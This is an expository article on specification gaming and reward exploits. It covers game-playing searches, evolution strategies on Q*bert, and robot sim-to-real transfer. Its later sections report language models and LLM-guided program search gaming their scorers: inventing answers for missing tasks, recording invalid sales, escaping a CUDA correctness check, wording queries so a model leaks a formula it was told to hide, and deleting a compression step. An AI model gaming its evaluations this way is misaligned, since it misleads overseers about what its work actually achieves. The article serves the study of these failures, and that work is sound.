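Random search can find a real trick if the task is small enough. Cook and colleagues used a practice version of the platform game *Celeste Classic*, which they repeatedly reset to a level with a pit of spikes. They played randomly generated inputs that could change only on every fifth frame. After a short series of runs, the program rediscovered the spike jump. Spikes in this game kill the player only if the player is moving towards them, so the player can jump up through them from below, land and jump off again.

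Cook and colleagues point out that rediscovering a known trick is easier than finding a new one. A search that has found the spike jump will keep finding it with slightly different timing or irrelevant button presses, and it is hard to write a rule that excludes every version. They suggest changing the score instead, for example by counting only runs that cross the spikes faster than the known trick.

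### A year of searching for the fastest Arkanoid

In *Arkanoid*, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball and break all the blocks. Until 2019, the best tool-assisted run of the NES version took 12 minutes and 26.80 seconds, made by a player called Baxter in 2007. Another player, Chef Stef, then beat it by 1 minute and 13 seconds with inputs generated entirely by a program. Chef Stef explains on TASVideos how the search worked and why, contrary to Boing Boing's (2019) report, the program could not have tried every possible input.

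In *Arkanoid*, the player's actions usually don't matter while the ball is in the air, so a decision comes up only once or twice a second. When the ball lands on top of the paddle, for instance, it can leave at only six angles. Chef Stef's program ran the game from a saved state to the next decision point, saved a new state for each possible outcome, and continued from each of those. It dropped a branch when a ball was lost or the branch had taken longer than the best known solution. A 10-second level has 256⁶⁰⁰ possible inputs, a number with 1,445 digits, but only about 10¹⁵ sequences of decisions.

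Even this search was too large for an emulator, because an early version inside BizHawk tried only thousands of paths an hour and Chef Stef needed to try billions. So Chef Stef disassembled the game's code and rewrote the parts that affect play in a faster language, leaving out graphics and sound. To check the copy, Chef Stef fed it Baxter's inputs, compared its memory with the emulator's, and fixed the differences until the whole run played back perfectly. The search then took about a year on six processor cores.

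It saved time on 33 of the 35 ordinary levels. The final run deliberately uses a solution seven frames slower than the best one known on level 16, and one five frames slower on level 29. The game's random numbers depend partly on the player's points, and the slower solutions gave a points total that saved more time later. A search that kept only the fastest solution for each level would have missed this saving.

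For most levels, the search needed shortcuts that might have made it miss better solutions. Chef Stef listed a handful of levels as exhaustively searched, including level 13 and the final boss, and called their solutions optimal unless the program or the rewritten game contained a mistake.

eien86 (2023), in *Submission #8315*, beat the run by another 905 frames, about 15 seconds, and both of those levels were among the improvements. Level 13 took 461 frames instead of 475, and the boss died after 744 instead of 763. This program ran an ordinary emulator core for a month on a computer with 64 cores. It allowed any paddle position when the ball was within reach, but to limit the number of possibilities it never let the paddle stand still.

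It is still unclear why the earlier search missed these solutions. A member who compared the runs in the TASVideos discussion found one clear difference. On level 32, the faster run loses a ball, and Chef Stef's program had dropped every branch that lost one. On level 24, however, the ball takes the same path in both runs until the faster one collects a bonus item a frame or two earlier, an option the first program was supposed to have tried. An exhaustive search covers only the moves and rules its author put into it, and when one of them is wrong, the result still looks like proof that nothing better exists.

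The newer program's reward was flawed because it left out the time *Arkanoid* spends counting points at the end of a level. On level 23, the program broke all the blocks more than a second sooner than Chef Stef's run but finished 26 frames later. The game adds new points to the player's total a little at a time, and the next level starts only when the counting is done. The program's solution broke many blocks at the end, which left a long count. Earning more points can shorten the count, since 250 outstanding points take seven frames to add and 300 take three. eien86 had not known about this mechanism and planned to include it in the reward next time.

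### Playing the run on a real console

Speedrunners can test a run by playing it back on the original hardware, which TASVideos calls console verification. A small device plugs into the console in place of a controller and supplies the recorded button presses. According to the TASVideos guide, most devices time each press by tracking when the console checks its controller. Emulator files usually store one input per frame, but most consoles don't handle input that way. The run's author therefore first plays the recorded run in the emulator while a script converts it to a suitable format, according to the TASVideos instructions.

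If the emulator and the conversion are accurate, the console reproduces the emulator's run, including any game bugs it exploits. Mario's stomp from below should therefore work on both. A trick that depends on an error in the emulator will fail on the console, and the rest of the run usually fails too, because the later inputs only work if the trick did. Robot builders can't expect such close agreement when they move a controller from a simulator to hardware.

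In *Console De-Verified*, Alyosha started a public record of runs that failed this test. In one run of the Game Boy Color game *The Legend of Zelda: Oracle of Seasons*, the hero, Link, picks up a key and walks over a pit in the emulator, but falls in on the console. Alyosha eventually traced the failure to the contents of the memory at the start, though at first it looked as if the console was applying the inputs one frame too early. The game relied on working memory that it had never set, and the emulator had also filled the cartridge's save memory with zeros when the correct value was 255.

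A replay can fail even when the emulator is right. Two of the failures in Alyosha's thread disappeared when somebody corrected a small timing error in the conversion. Another run worked only after its author had used a different cartridge to prepare the console's memory, because the game drew its random numbers from the memory's contents at power-on. Such a run is possible on the console, but it won't work every time the machine is switched on.

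Emulator errors can also make a run look worse than it is. In a Japanese Game Boy game about a carpenter, the character finished the level every time on the console but failed to in the emulator, which had the timing of some graphics slightly wrong.

Small repairs are common. In a TASVideos discussion, one member described a run of *Sonic Advance* that needed one extra frame of delay before it would replay. The member thought such a run should still count as verified because the change did not affect the gameplay.

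TASVideos does not currently require runs to be verified on a console, but it bans any technique that works only because of an emulation bug. A run must start either when the console is switched on or from save data that a second input file can produce after switching it on. Runs normally may not start from a state saved in the emulator, and an author who sets the starting memory by hand must show that a console could start that way. The finished file must replay from beginning to end on an official release of an approved emulator.

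One member in Alyosha's thread argued that this was too lenient, and that a corrected version should replace any official run that fails on the console without changes. Another replied that the rule forbids exploiting the emulator's errors, and that an author who merely suffers from slightly wrong timing has not broken it. If a published run contains a known emulator bug, the rules let a slower run that avoids the bug replace it.

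## Evolution strategies on the Atari game Q*bert

Speedrunners look for exploits on purpose, but a search aimed only at scoring points can find them too. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy from the 1970s. In *Q\*bert*, one network triggered a bug that earned it almost a million points.

### A network that plays from the screen

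In *Q\*bert*, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes the colour of each cube by landing on it. The level ends when every cube has changed. Enemies chase the player, who loses a life by jumping off the pyramid.

The Freiburg network has about 1.7 million parameters. Its input is the last four processed frames of the game, shrunk to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. It outputs one number for each joystick action, and for the next four frames the program plays the action with the highest number.

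The team trained the network with what they call a canonical evolution strategy:

1. Make 798 copies of the current network θ and add noise σεᵢ to the parameters of each.
2. Let each copy play one episode of up to 25,000 steps, and rank the copies by score.
3. Keep the top 50 and update θ ← θ + σ · Σ wⱼεⱼ, where ε₁ is the noise of the best copy and ε₅₀ that of the fiftieth. Go back to step 1.

The weight wⱼ is proportional to log(50.5) − log(j), and the weights add up to 1. The best copy gets about 8% of the total weight, the tenth 3%, and the fiftieth 0.02%. The weights depend only on rank, so a top copy that scores a million gets the same weight as one that beats the runner-up by a single point.

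OpenAI's variant, which Salimans and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, uses every copy, not only the best 50. It tries both adding and subtracting each noise vector, and feeds the result into a modern optimizer. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote their own version for comparison because OpenAI had not released its Atari code.

Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours. The team trained three networks per game with each method, on eight games, and tested every finished network in 30 episodes. The canonical strategy did significantly better in nine of the 24 comparisons and significantly worse in seven. These are the results for *Q\*bert*, as the mean score and standard deviation over the 30 test episodes:

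| Training run | OpenAI's variant | Canonical strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 12,775 ± 0 | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Second | 5,075 ± 0 | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Third | 4,300 ± 0 | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

After a fifth of the training time, the best network trained with the canonical evolution strategy had scored only 8,000. More searching gave the algorithm more chances to find the bug, as with the faulty wall in the simulated room.

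### Luring the enemy and breaking the level

One of the networks collected some points at the start and then stopped progressing through the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died too. The network lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the cycle.

The game awards points for eliminating the enemy and an extra life for the points, so this loop doesn't rely on a bug. It resembles the circling bicycle, which also collected reward without making progress. The team had made the loop possible by letting an episode continue after a death, so that networks could learn strategies that span several lives. If the first death had ended the episode, jumping off would have been a very poor move.

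The other exploit did involve a bug. A network finished the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The cubes started to blink and the game did not advance to the next round, but the score rose to nearly a million by the end of the episode. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened. They call it a bug in the game, but they do not report trying it on a real console, which could have ruled out an error in the emulator.

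The same algorithm also got stuck in the submarine game *Seaquest*, where most of the networks steered the submarine to the bottom and fired left and right until the oxygen ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think this strategy was hard for the search to escape because it scored much better than random play. A network that surfaced for air at the wrong moments would probably have scored lower.

### Reacting to the screen

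A tool-assisted speedrun replays a fixed list of inputs, but a network chooses its inputs from what is on the screen, so it can respond the same way whenever an enemy comes close, even if the enemy arrives slightly earlier or later. Unlike automatic players that search in an emulator, the network cannot try a move and then undo it.

Each episode in the Freiburg tests began with a random number of steps, up to 30, in which the program did nothing. This delay could put a fixed list of inputs out of step with the enemies. All three networks trained with OpenAI's variant got exactly the same score in every one of their 30 tests, as one would expect if they adjusted to the delay. But the delay may also have made no difference to the game. Replaying a fixed list of inputs from the same 30 starts would have shown which explanation was right.

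The network that triggered the bug could not do so reliably. It scored low in 22 of 30 test episodes, which all used the same parameters but started slightly differently. Although the network reacted to the screen, small changes in the starting conditions could still make it fail.

### What 263,242 ± 433,050 means

The published mean and standard deviation are enough to work out roughly what happened in the two groups of episodes. Suppose that the network scored L in each of the 22 poor episodes and H in each of the eight good ones. Then

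(22L + 8H)/30 = 263,242.

When scores take only two values, the standard deviation is their difference multiplied by the square root of the product of the two shares:

(H − L) · √(22/30 · 8/30) = 433,050.

The square root is 0.4422, so H − L is about 979,300. Putting this into the first equation gives L ≈ 2,100 and H ≈ 981,400, and this value of H fits the report of nearly a million points.

The high estimate is fairly reliable, but the low one is not, because it is a small difference between two large numbers. Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not say how they calculated the standard deviation. If they divided by 29 instead of 30, as many statistics programs do, the two scores become about 6,500 and 969,300. The real scores within each group probably varied, and accounting for that would also raise the estimate for the poor episodes.

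No episode scored anywhere near the mean of 263,242. A typical one scored a few thousand points, and a lucky one scored almost four times the mean. Because the scores fell into two widely separated clusters, the mean and standard deviation describe them poorly. Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean, for example, gives about −170,000, an impossible score in this game.

The mean also depends heavily on how many episodes happen to trigger the bug, since each additional one adds about 32,600 points. The table would have shown about 198,000 with six such episodes instead of eight, and about 328,500 with ten. The network was still collecting points when it reached the limit of 25,000 steps, so a longer limit would presumably have raised the mean without any change to the network.

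The median, or middle, of the 30 scores would be one of the low ones, so by that measure the million-point network looks worse than the one from OpenAI's variant that scored 12,775 every time. If all 22 poor episodes were below 12,775, a randomly chosen episode of the steadier network would beat one of the million-point network 73% of the time. The team's significance test compares ranks, so in this case its result would be in the steadier network's favour, even though the other network's mean is 20 times as high.

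Testing the network once would have a 73% chance of missing the bug, and testing it five times would still have a 21% chance. Reporting that eight of 30 episodes triggered the bug is much more informative than reporting the mean, because it shows that there are two kinds of episode and how common each one is.

The training procedure may have contributed to the inconsistency. Each copy played only one episode, so a copy that would trigger the bug a quarter of the time could rank as high as one that would always trigger it. Over many rounds, reliable copies would reach the top 50 more often, but selection favoured them only weakly.

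### Do stronger optimizers exploit less?

Evolution strategies are crude, but research on language models suggests that systems trained with better methods, or systems that understand their task, would still exploit such loopholes.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a language model can score well through an action that its developers and users did not intend. Three involve coding or a command line:

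- In the data-entry setting, the model has to complete several tasks stored in text files, but one of the files is empty. The scoring code checks only that every task has an answer in the right format. The model exploits this if it invents an answer and doesn't mention that the task was missing.
- The other two are programming problems, one easy set and one hard, in which one of the tests expects a wrong result. Only a model that gives up on solving the actual problem can pass every test.

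The remaining five include a sales job where the model can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale, and a customer-service job where it can withhold the feedback form from angry customers.

The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models to see what training does. The later model in each pair had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning, which rewards a model for working its way to answers that a program can check. It exploited the settings more often than the earlier model in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. These increases are relative, so a model that started at 10% would end up between about 13% and 27%. The rate rose least in a pair whose earlier model had already been trained on other models' written reasoning. Averaged over the models, the exploit rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

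Part of the rise may come from greater ability rather than greater inclination. The earlier models had more trouble with complicated settings such as data entry, and a model has to be able to get through a task to exploit it. The researchers also could not tell how much the training rewarded specific exploits and how much it taught a style of reasoning that leads to them. Directly telling the models not to use the exploit lowered the rate for every model they tried except one whose rate was already low, but it did not bring the rate to zero.

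The study compares models before and after training, so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning compares with an evolutionary method on the same task. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) come closer to that comparison in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real regulations in which people had once found loopholes, removed the amendments that closed those loopholes, and turned each regulation into a simulated environment with a score. A language model then proposed strategies without being told to look for loopholes. Whenever a strategy exploited one, the program added a rule against it, so the next strategies had to be different.

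Three methods got the same number of attempts. Reinforcement learning changed the model. An evolutionary method left the model unchanged and used it to mutate and recombine a population of prompts. The third method drew all its strategies from the unchanged model at once, without feedback.

| Method | Known loopholes matched by the first strategy | Known loopholes matched by all strategies | Strategies that matched a known loophole |
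|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44.37% | 61.25% | 90.85% |
| Evolution of prompts | 43.44% | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Sampling without feedback | 33.75% | 53.75% | 84.34% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes, but the evolutionary method found 87% as many and nearly matched it on the first strategy. Even plain sampling found more than half of the loopholes. Another language model decided which strategies matched, and it agreed with human judges on 93 of 100 sampled cases, so small differences in the table mean little. Most of these loopholes were apparently easy to find, and a stronger method mainly added the harder ones.

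### A claim that evolution strategies cheat less

There is one result in favour of the older method. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied an evolution strategy to language models with up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 noisy copies per round. In one experiment they trained a model to give short answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|,

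which takes no account of whether the answer is right. They compared the evolution strategy with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols, which earn a high reward if they have the right length. It did so when the researchers applied little or no penalty for drifting away from the original model. A larger penalty prevented it. The evolution strategy had no such penalty, reached a similar reward, and did not produce the nonsense.

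Qiu and colleagues think this is because an evolution strategy improves the average score of many slightly different copies of a model. Suppose an exploit scores 1 point but works in only 5% of the copies, while an honest short answer scores 0.9 in nearly all of them. The honest answer then has the higher average. GRPO also adds randomness at every word, which gives it many chances to find a nonsense symbol that scores well.

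The *Q\*bert* experiment shows the limits of this protection. The canonical strategy keeps only the best 50 of 798 copies, so an exploit that works in one copy out of 16 can account for all 50. The version for language models uses every copy but weights each by how far its score is from the average, so a few copies with a million points would still dominate the update.

The evidence is also thin. It comes from one task and one model, with four runs per setting, and the method's own developers reported it. On their main test, an arithmetic puzzle, they had found the evolution strategy far more accurate than GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) repeated that comparison and added three more tests. The two methods came within three or four percentage points of each other, and GRPO was usually ahead. These results concern accuracy, not exploits, but they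 are a reason to wait for independent results before relying on the claim about exploits.

### Programs that evolve with a language model's help

In recent systems, a language model proposes mutations to computer programs. A scoring program runs and scores each candidate, and the best survive. These mutations are much more sensible than random noise, yet the systems exploit their scoring programs in the same way.

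In February 2025, Sakana AI announced a system that evolved faster code for graphics processors. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana then admitted that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the scoring code, which sometimes let it escape the check for correct results. The company later introduced a more robust benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*.

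Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, saw similar behaviour when they used Google's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a program can check only a finite number of points. The search sometimes exploited the gaps between those points, much as Cheney's soft robots did with the gaps between contact checks.

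Georgiev and colleagues also set up a game in which an evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function, earning 1,000 units for each correct answer. It could spend 1 unit to see the function's value at a point, or 10 units to put a simple question to a cheap language model that had been given the function and instructed not to reveal it. At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded their questions so that the model repeated the formula in its reply, which might begin "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic". After that, the search mostly made the programs faster at getting the formula. The researchers stopped this by allowing only "yes" or "no" as replies.

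Other users of AlphaEvolve have had to design their scores with this in mind. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) warns that without a smooth score, this kind of search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes in the evaluator. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes checking whether an apparently perfect score came from weak tests or a defect in the scoring. Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve customers, *Reward hacking prevention*, lists such exploits among the risks.

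The case with the clearest numbers is *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026). While a language model reads a long text, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word), which takes up a lot of memory. The researchers evolved programs that choose which tokens to keep, and tested them with a budget of 12%. In two of four runs, the reported score on a test of finding information in long texts was 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model without compression.

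The researchers found this suspicious, so they checked which tokens the programs kept and saw that they kept all of them. The original code sorted the tokens so that the most important came last, then cut off the rest. A mutation had deleted the five characters that removed the other tokens. The evaluator never counted the tokens, so a program that did no compression looked like the best compressor.

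When the researchers restored the cut, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, well below the 84.5 of the study's best method. They had noticed the problem because discarding 88% of the tokens should have lowered the scores. If the faulty code had kept only half the tokens, its score might have looked like ordinary progress.

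## Moving evolved controllers to physical hardware

Unlike a speedrun replayed on a console, a controller copied from a simulator to a robot rarely behaves exactly as it did in simulation, and it usually performs worse. This reality gap exists because a simulator leaves out most of the world and models the rest slightly wrong. The gap tends to be larger for the highest-scoring controller in a search than for an ordinary candidate.

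### How selection widens the gap

A controller's simulated score can be written as

S = T + E,

where T is the distance the physical robot would travel and E is the simulator's error for that controller. E is positive for the controllers that the simulator flatters and negative for those it underrates.

Suppose the real distances average 2 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. Both follow bell curves and are independent of each other. A candidate picked at random then shows no gap on average, but the top scorer owes its place partly to a high E. The share of its lead over the average that comes from error is, on average,

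0.5² / (1² + 0.5²) = 20%.

The best of 48 candidates scores about 4.5 metres in the simulator and travels 4.0 on the floor, while the best of 10,000 scores 6.3 and travels 5.4. The larger search still found a better robot, but the gap between simulated and real distance grew from 0.5 metres to 0.9.

Simulator error also accounts for a larger share of the winner's lead as a search goes on. Late in a run, most candidates are close relatives, and their real distances may have a standard deviation of only 0.25 metres. If the errors still have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, they account for 80% of the lead. In an outright exploit such as the 40-metre throw, nearly the whole score is error.

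Unlike luck, E is the same in every simulated run, so detecting it requires tests on the physical robot, which are slow. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, cites an experiment by Floreano and Mondada that evolved obstacle avoidance directly on a small wheeled robot. It took 65 hours to run 100 generations, even though obstacle avoidance is one of the simplest robot tasks.

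### Too little noise and too much

Physical sensors and motors never respond exactly the same way twice, so an obvious remedy is to add random noise to the simulator. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (*Noise and The Reality Gap*, 1995) tested how much to add. They used the Khepera, a round, two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across whose eight infrared sensors can also measure ambient light.

The simulator was based on measurements of the robot. For each infrared sensor, it traced ten rays and summed cos θ · (3515/d² − 91.4) over them, where θ is the angle of the ray and d is the distance to the nearest object. The two constants came from fitting the formula to real readings. The simulator updated ten times a second.

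The robot had two tasks. In one, it had to keep moving around a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or the four cylinders inside. In the other, it had to reach a desk lamp at the far end of a larger arena. For each task, the researchers ran five searches without noise, five with noise of the size they had measured on the robot, and five with twice that much. Each search tested 1,000 controllers in two 20-second trials each. The researchers then copied the 30 resulting controllers to the Khepera and scored each one out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation, and again out of ten for how closely the robot reproduced that behaviour.

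| Task | Simulated noise | Quality in simulation | Match with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Seeking the light | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Seeking the light | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Seeking the light | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers awarded these marks by eye, and each average covers only five controllers, but the pattern is the same in both tasks. When the tasks are pooled, the match with measured noise is two points better than with no noise (about three times the standard error of the difference) and 1.8 points better than with double noise (about two and a half times the standard error).

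A controller can come to depend on the wrong amount of noise in its simulator. One obstacle avoider evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees, which took it around the simulated room forever. Its network couldn't sense objects on one side because it had never needed to. The physical Khepera robot's turns were never exactly 90 degrees. If each turn is off by a random 3 degrees, the heading is typically off by about 13 degrees after 20 turns (3 × √20), and the robot can't detect the error. It ended up hitting objects.

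Too much simulated noise caused a stranger failure. One light seeker from the double-noise runs used two light sensors, each driving the opposite wheel, as in Braitenberg's textbook vehicle. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were barely lit, and neither reading was high enough to turn a wheel. In the simulator, random noise sometimes pushed both readings over the threshold, and the robot moved forward. The physical Khepera jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and occasionally backed into the rear wall.

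Doubling the noise can greatly change how such a controller behaves. Suppose each reading sits one unit below the threshold and the real noise has a standard deviation of half a unit. Each sensor then crosses the threshold in 2.3% of updates, and both cross at once about every three minutes. If the standard deviation is one unit instead, each sensor crosses in 16% of updates, and both cross at once every four seconds.

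Noise at the measured level also produced the best behaviour inside the simulator, though Jakobi and colleagues think this was probably a coincidence. Without noise, a search can settle on strategies that work very well from some starting positions and very badly from others. With a lot of noise, the same controller can get very different scores in two otherwise identical trials, which makes scores a less reliable basis for selection.

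Noise did not fix a weakness in the score. The researchers had designed the obstacle-avoidance score to make robots turn both ways. Left and right turns cancelled out, while always turning to the same side lowered the score. Only two of the 15 controllers turned both ways, and they earned the two highest marks for quality. The others followed a wall or always turned the same way, which still scored well enough.

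The Khepera is also unusually easy to simulate because its motors are very accurate and it runs on a flat floor. Even so, Jakobi and colleagues had trouble modelling how its infrared and light sensing interfered with each other, and they expected careful simulation to become impractical for more complicated robots. They mention that controllers another group had evolved in a cruder Khepera simulator transferred badly but worked after a few more generations of evolution on the physical robot.

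### Making the wrong cues unreliable

Jakobi then proposed deliberately crude simulators. A controller can transfer from a very inaccurate simulator if it never uses the inaccurate parts, so the designer has to stop it from using them.

The designer first chooses a small set of facts about the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, such as how the wheels respond to commands and how the sensors respond to a straight wall. Jakobi calls this the base set. Everything else is in the simulator only because a simulated world needs some value for it, and the designer varies those values at random between trials. A controller that relies on any of them will do badly in some trials, so only a controller that relies on the base set alone can do well in all of them.

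The changes have to come between trials. The failed light seeker had plenty of noise in every trial, so a controller could rely on it. If the noise had been strong in some trials and weak in others, that controller would have stood still in the trials with weak noise and lost its high score.

Each controller also needs several trials. A controller that relies on a cue that is right half the time by chance has a 50% chance of passing one trial, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten in a row.

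The base set also needs some variation, because the designer's model of it is never exact. Small random changes to the set favour controllers that tolerate modelling errors of about the same size.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera robot in a T-shaped maze. On its way up the stem, the robot passed through a beam of light from one side, and at the junction it had to turn towards that side. The task therefore required memory, unlike the two 1995 tasks.

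The simulator, about 300 lines of code and two small tables, could model only an endless straight corridor, not a T-shaped maze. To simulate the junction, the program let the robot drive a certain distance along one corridor, then moved it to the middle of another and turned it 90 degrees. Because the infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, their readings after the move were much like those at a real junction. The main difference was behind the robot, where the simulated corridor had a wall and the real maze had an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest, so a controller could succeed reliably only by ignoring them.

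The program also randomized the dimensions and the robot's starting angle for every trial. The corridors were 13 to 23 cm wide, the first one was 40 to 60 cm long, the lit section measured 2 to 12 cm, and the robot could start up to 22.5 degrees off course. If the first corridor's length had been fixed, a controller could have evolved to turn after a set time without sensing the junction.

In a second experiment, controllers learned to steer a camera-equipped robot towards a triangle rather than a square. Jakobi reports that controllers reliable in simulation were extremely robust on both physical robots.

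The method is still difficult to apply, because the designer has to identify every accidental regularity in the simulator, and Jakobi warns that some are subtle. For example, if a sensor should return a value between 0 and 13 but the simulator always returns 7, a controller may come to depend on the 7. If the designer varies the simulator too much, however, no reliable controller evolves.

### A model that is right only about good walking

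An eight-legged robot is much harder to simulate than a Khepera. Its legs can collide, its belly can drag, and half of its 16 motors can push against the other half. In *Running Across the Reality Gap*, Jakobi avoided modelling any of this because none of it happens when the robot walks well, so the simulator only had to be accurate for good walking.

In this model, each leg adds its forward or backward movement to the speed of its side of the robot, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that is larger the lower the leg is. Take a side on which two legs push the body forwards at 0.1 while two others swing back for the next step. If the pushing legs are at 0.8 and the swinging legs at 0.2, the side moves at

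2 × (0.1 × 0.8) − 2 × (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.12.

This is physically absurd, since a leg in the air cannot slow the body. But a controller can raise the speed to 0.2 by pressing the pushing legs fully down and lifting the others as high as they go, which is how a real robot should walk. Penalties for losing balance and for dragging the belly removed other ways of scoring.

The creatures that drew energy from physics errors scored highest where their simulator was wrong. Jakobi's model is wrong over a far larger range of movements, but controllers score higher as their movements get closer to the range where it is right. A designer who cannot remove an error from a simulator can sometimes choose a scoring rule that does not reward exploiting it.

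Each test had four five-second phases in random order. The simulated robot had to walk forwards when its sensors detected nothing, turn away from an object on the left or right, and back off when its bumper touched something. Nearly every run produced a reliable controller within about 3,500 generations, which took 14 hours on a workstation and would have taken more than 11 weeks on the robot.

Jakobi states that these controllers worked on the physical robot but gives no measurements, because the robot's legs had no position sensors. He also reports a bug in an early version, which applied the penalty for losing balance more or less at random. Controllers from that version also walked satisfactorily, which suggests that this particular task left a lot of room for error.

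The approach works only if designers know in advance what good behaviour looks like and can model that behaviour more easily than the alternatives. It would not have suited a search for new gaits, such as the six-legged robot's walk on its elbows.

### Letting a few physical trials guide the search

In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux made the search optimise both the simulated score and how well the behaviour is likely to transfer.

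During the search, the program occasionally runs a controller on the physical robot and measures how much its behaviour differs from its behaviour in simulation. A statistical model uses these measurements to predict the difference for every controller that has run only in simulation. The predictions are based on the assumption that controllers that behave alike in simulation will transfer about equally well.

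The search does not add the two values together. It keeps a controller unless some other controller is at least as good on both and better on one. Suppose three controllers have these values:

| Controller | Distance in the simulator | Predicted difference on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 m | 4.0 m |
| B | 5.5 m | 0.4 m |
| C | 5.0 m | 1.0 m |

The search discards C because B travels farther and should transfer better. It keeps both A and B, so the designer can weigh A's extra 1.5 metres of simulated distance against B's better expected transfer. An ordinary search would have kept only A.

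Koos, Mouret and Doncieux tried this on two robots: an e-puck that had to navigate and a four-legged robot with eight motors that had to walk. On both, the search found controllers that performed and transferred well after only about ten trials on the physical robot. They compared it with other methods, including a noise-based one modelled on Jakobi's.

Ten trials can reveal only broad differences, such as fast, jerky gaits transferring worse than slow ones. An exploit confined to a narrow range of movements could fall between the tested controllers, and the model would then predict that it transfers well. The predictions also apply only to the robot and floor used in the trials.

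### Randomising the physics and paying for it

Domain randomisation is a modern method closely related to Jakobi's random corridors. The controller learns in many versions of a simulator, and the designer randomly varies properties such as friction, mass, motor strength, sensor delay or lighting between them, hoping that the physical world will fall within the range.

In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used domain randomisation to train a neural network to locate objects in camera images. They trained it only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

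In 2018, OpenAI applied the idea to movement, using reinforcement learning instead of evolution to train a robot hand to turn a block to one requested position after another. When a motion-tracking system supplied the block's position, the hand trained with randomised physics managed a median of 13 turns before it failed, compared with zero for a hand trained without randomisation. But training with randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience, while reaching similar performance in a fixed simulator took about three.

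Computing time is only part of the price. A controller that has to work everywhere may do worse in each place than one built for that place. Take a driverless cart that must always be able to stop within 5 metres. Its highest safe speed is

v = √(2μgd),

where μ is the grip of the floor, g is 9.8 metres per second squared and d is the stopping distance. On a floor with μ = 0.8, the cart can safely drive at 8.9 metres a second. If μ may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 and the cart cannot tell which, it has to drive at 4.4 metres a second on every floor. A cart that can measure its grip while driving escapes most of this cost, because it can adjust to each floor.

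Randomising the floor doesn't guarantee that the search will find the safe speed. Suppose each trial scores the cart's speed, or zero if it fails to stop in time, and the simulator draws μ evenly from the range. The best average score then comes from driving at 5.1 metres a second and failing on 11% of the floors. That cart averages 4.5, while a cart that never fails averages 4.4. To favour the safe cart, the designer could score each controller by its worst trial or give each failure a large negative score. Jakobi's requirement that a controller do well in every trial has the same purpose.

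### A circuit that grew into its chip

A designer can also skip the simulator and run every candidate on the hardware. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, did this with an electronic circuit instead of a robot. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. The evolving circuit occupied a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits described it completely.

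The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal within 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts 200,000 times as long.

A genetic algorithm with a population of 50 loaded each candidate onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones in random order, and added up the output voltage during each. The score was

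F = (1/10) · |k₁ · (sum for the five 1 kHz tones) − k₂ · (sum for the five 10 kHz tones)|.

The two constants are almost equal, but without them, slight differences in how the equipment measured the two tones gave a small score to circuits that merely connected the input to the output. The search then got stuck at this useless local optimum. An earlier score, which recorded only whether the output counted as high or low, had also failed because it did not reward small improvements. Thompson still had to get the score right even though he tested the circuits on physical hardware instead of in a simulator.

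The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input, and by about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks.

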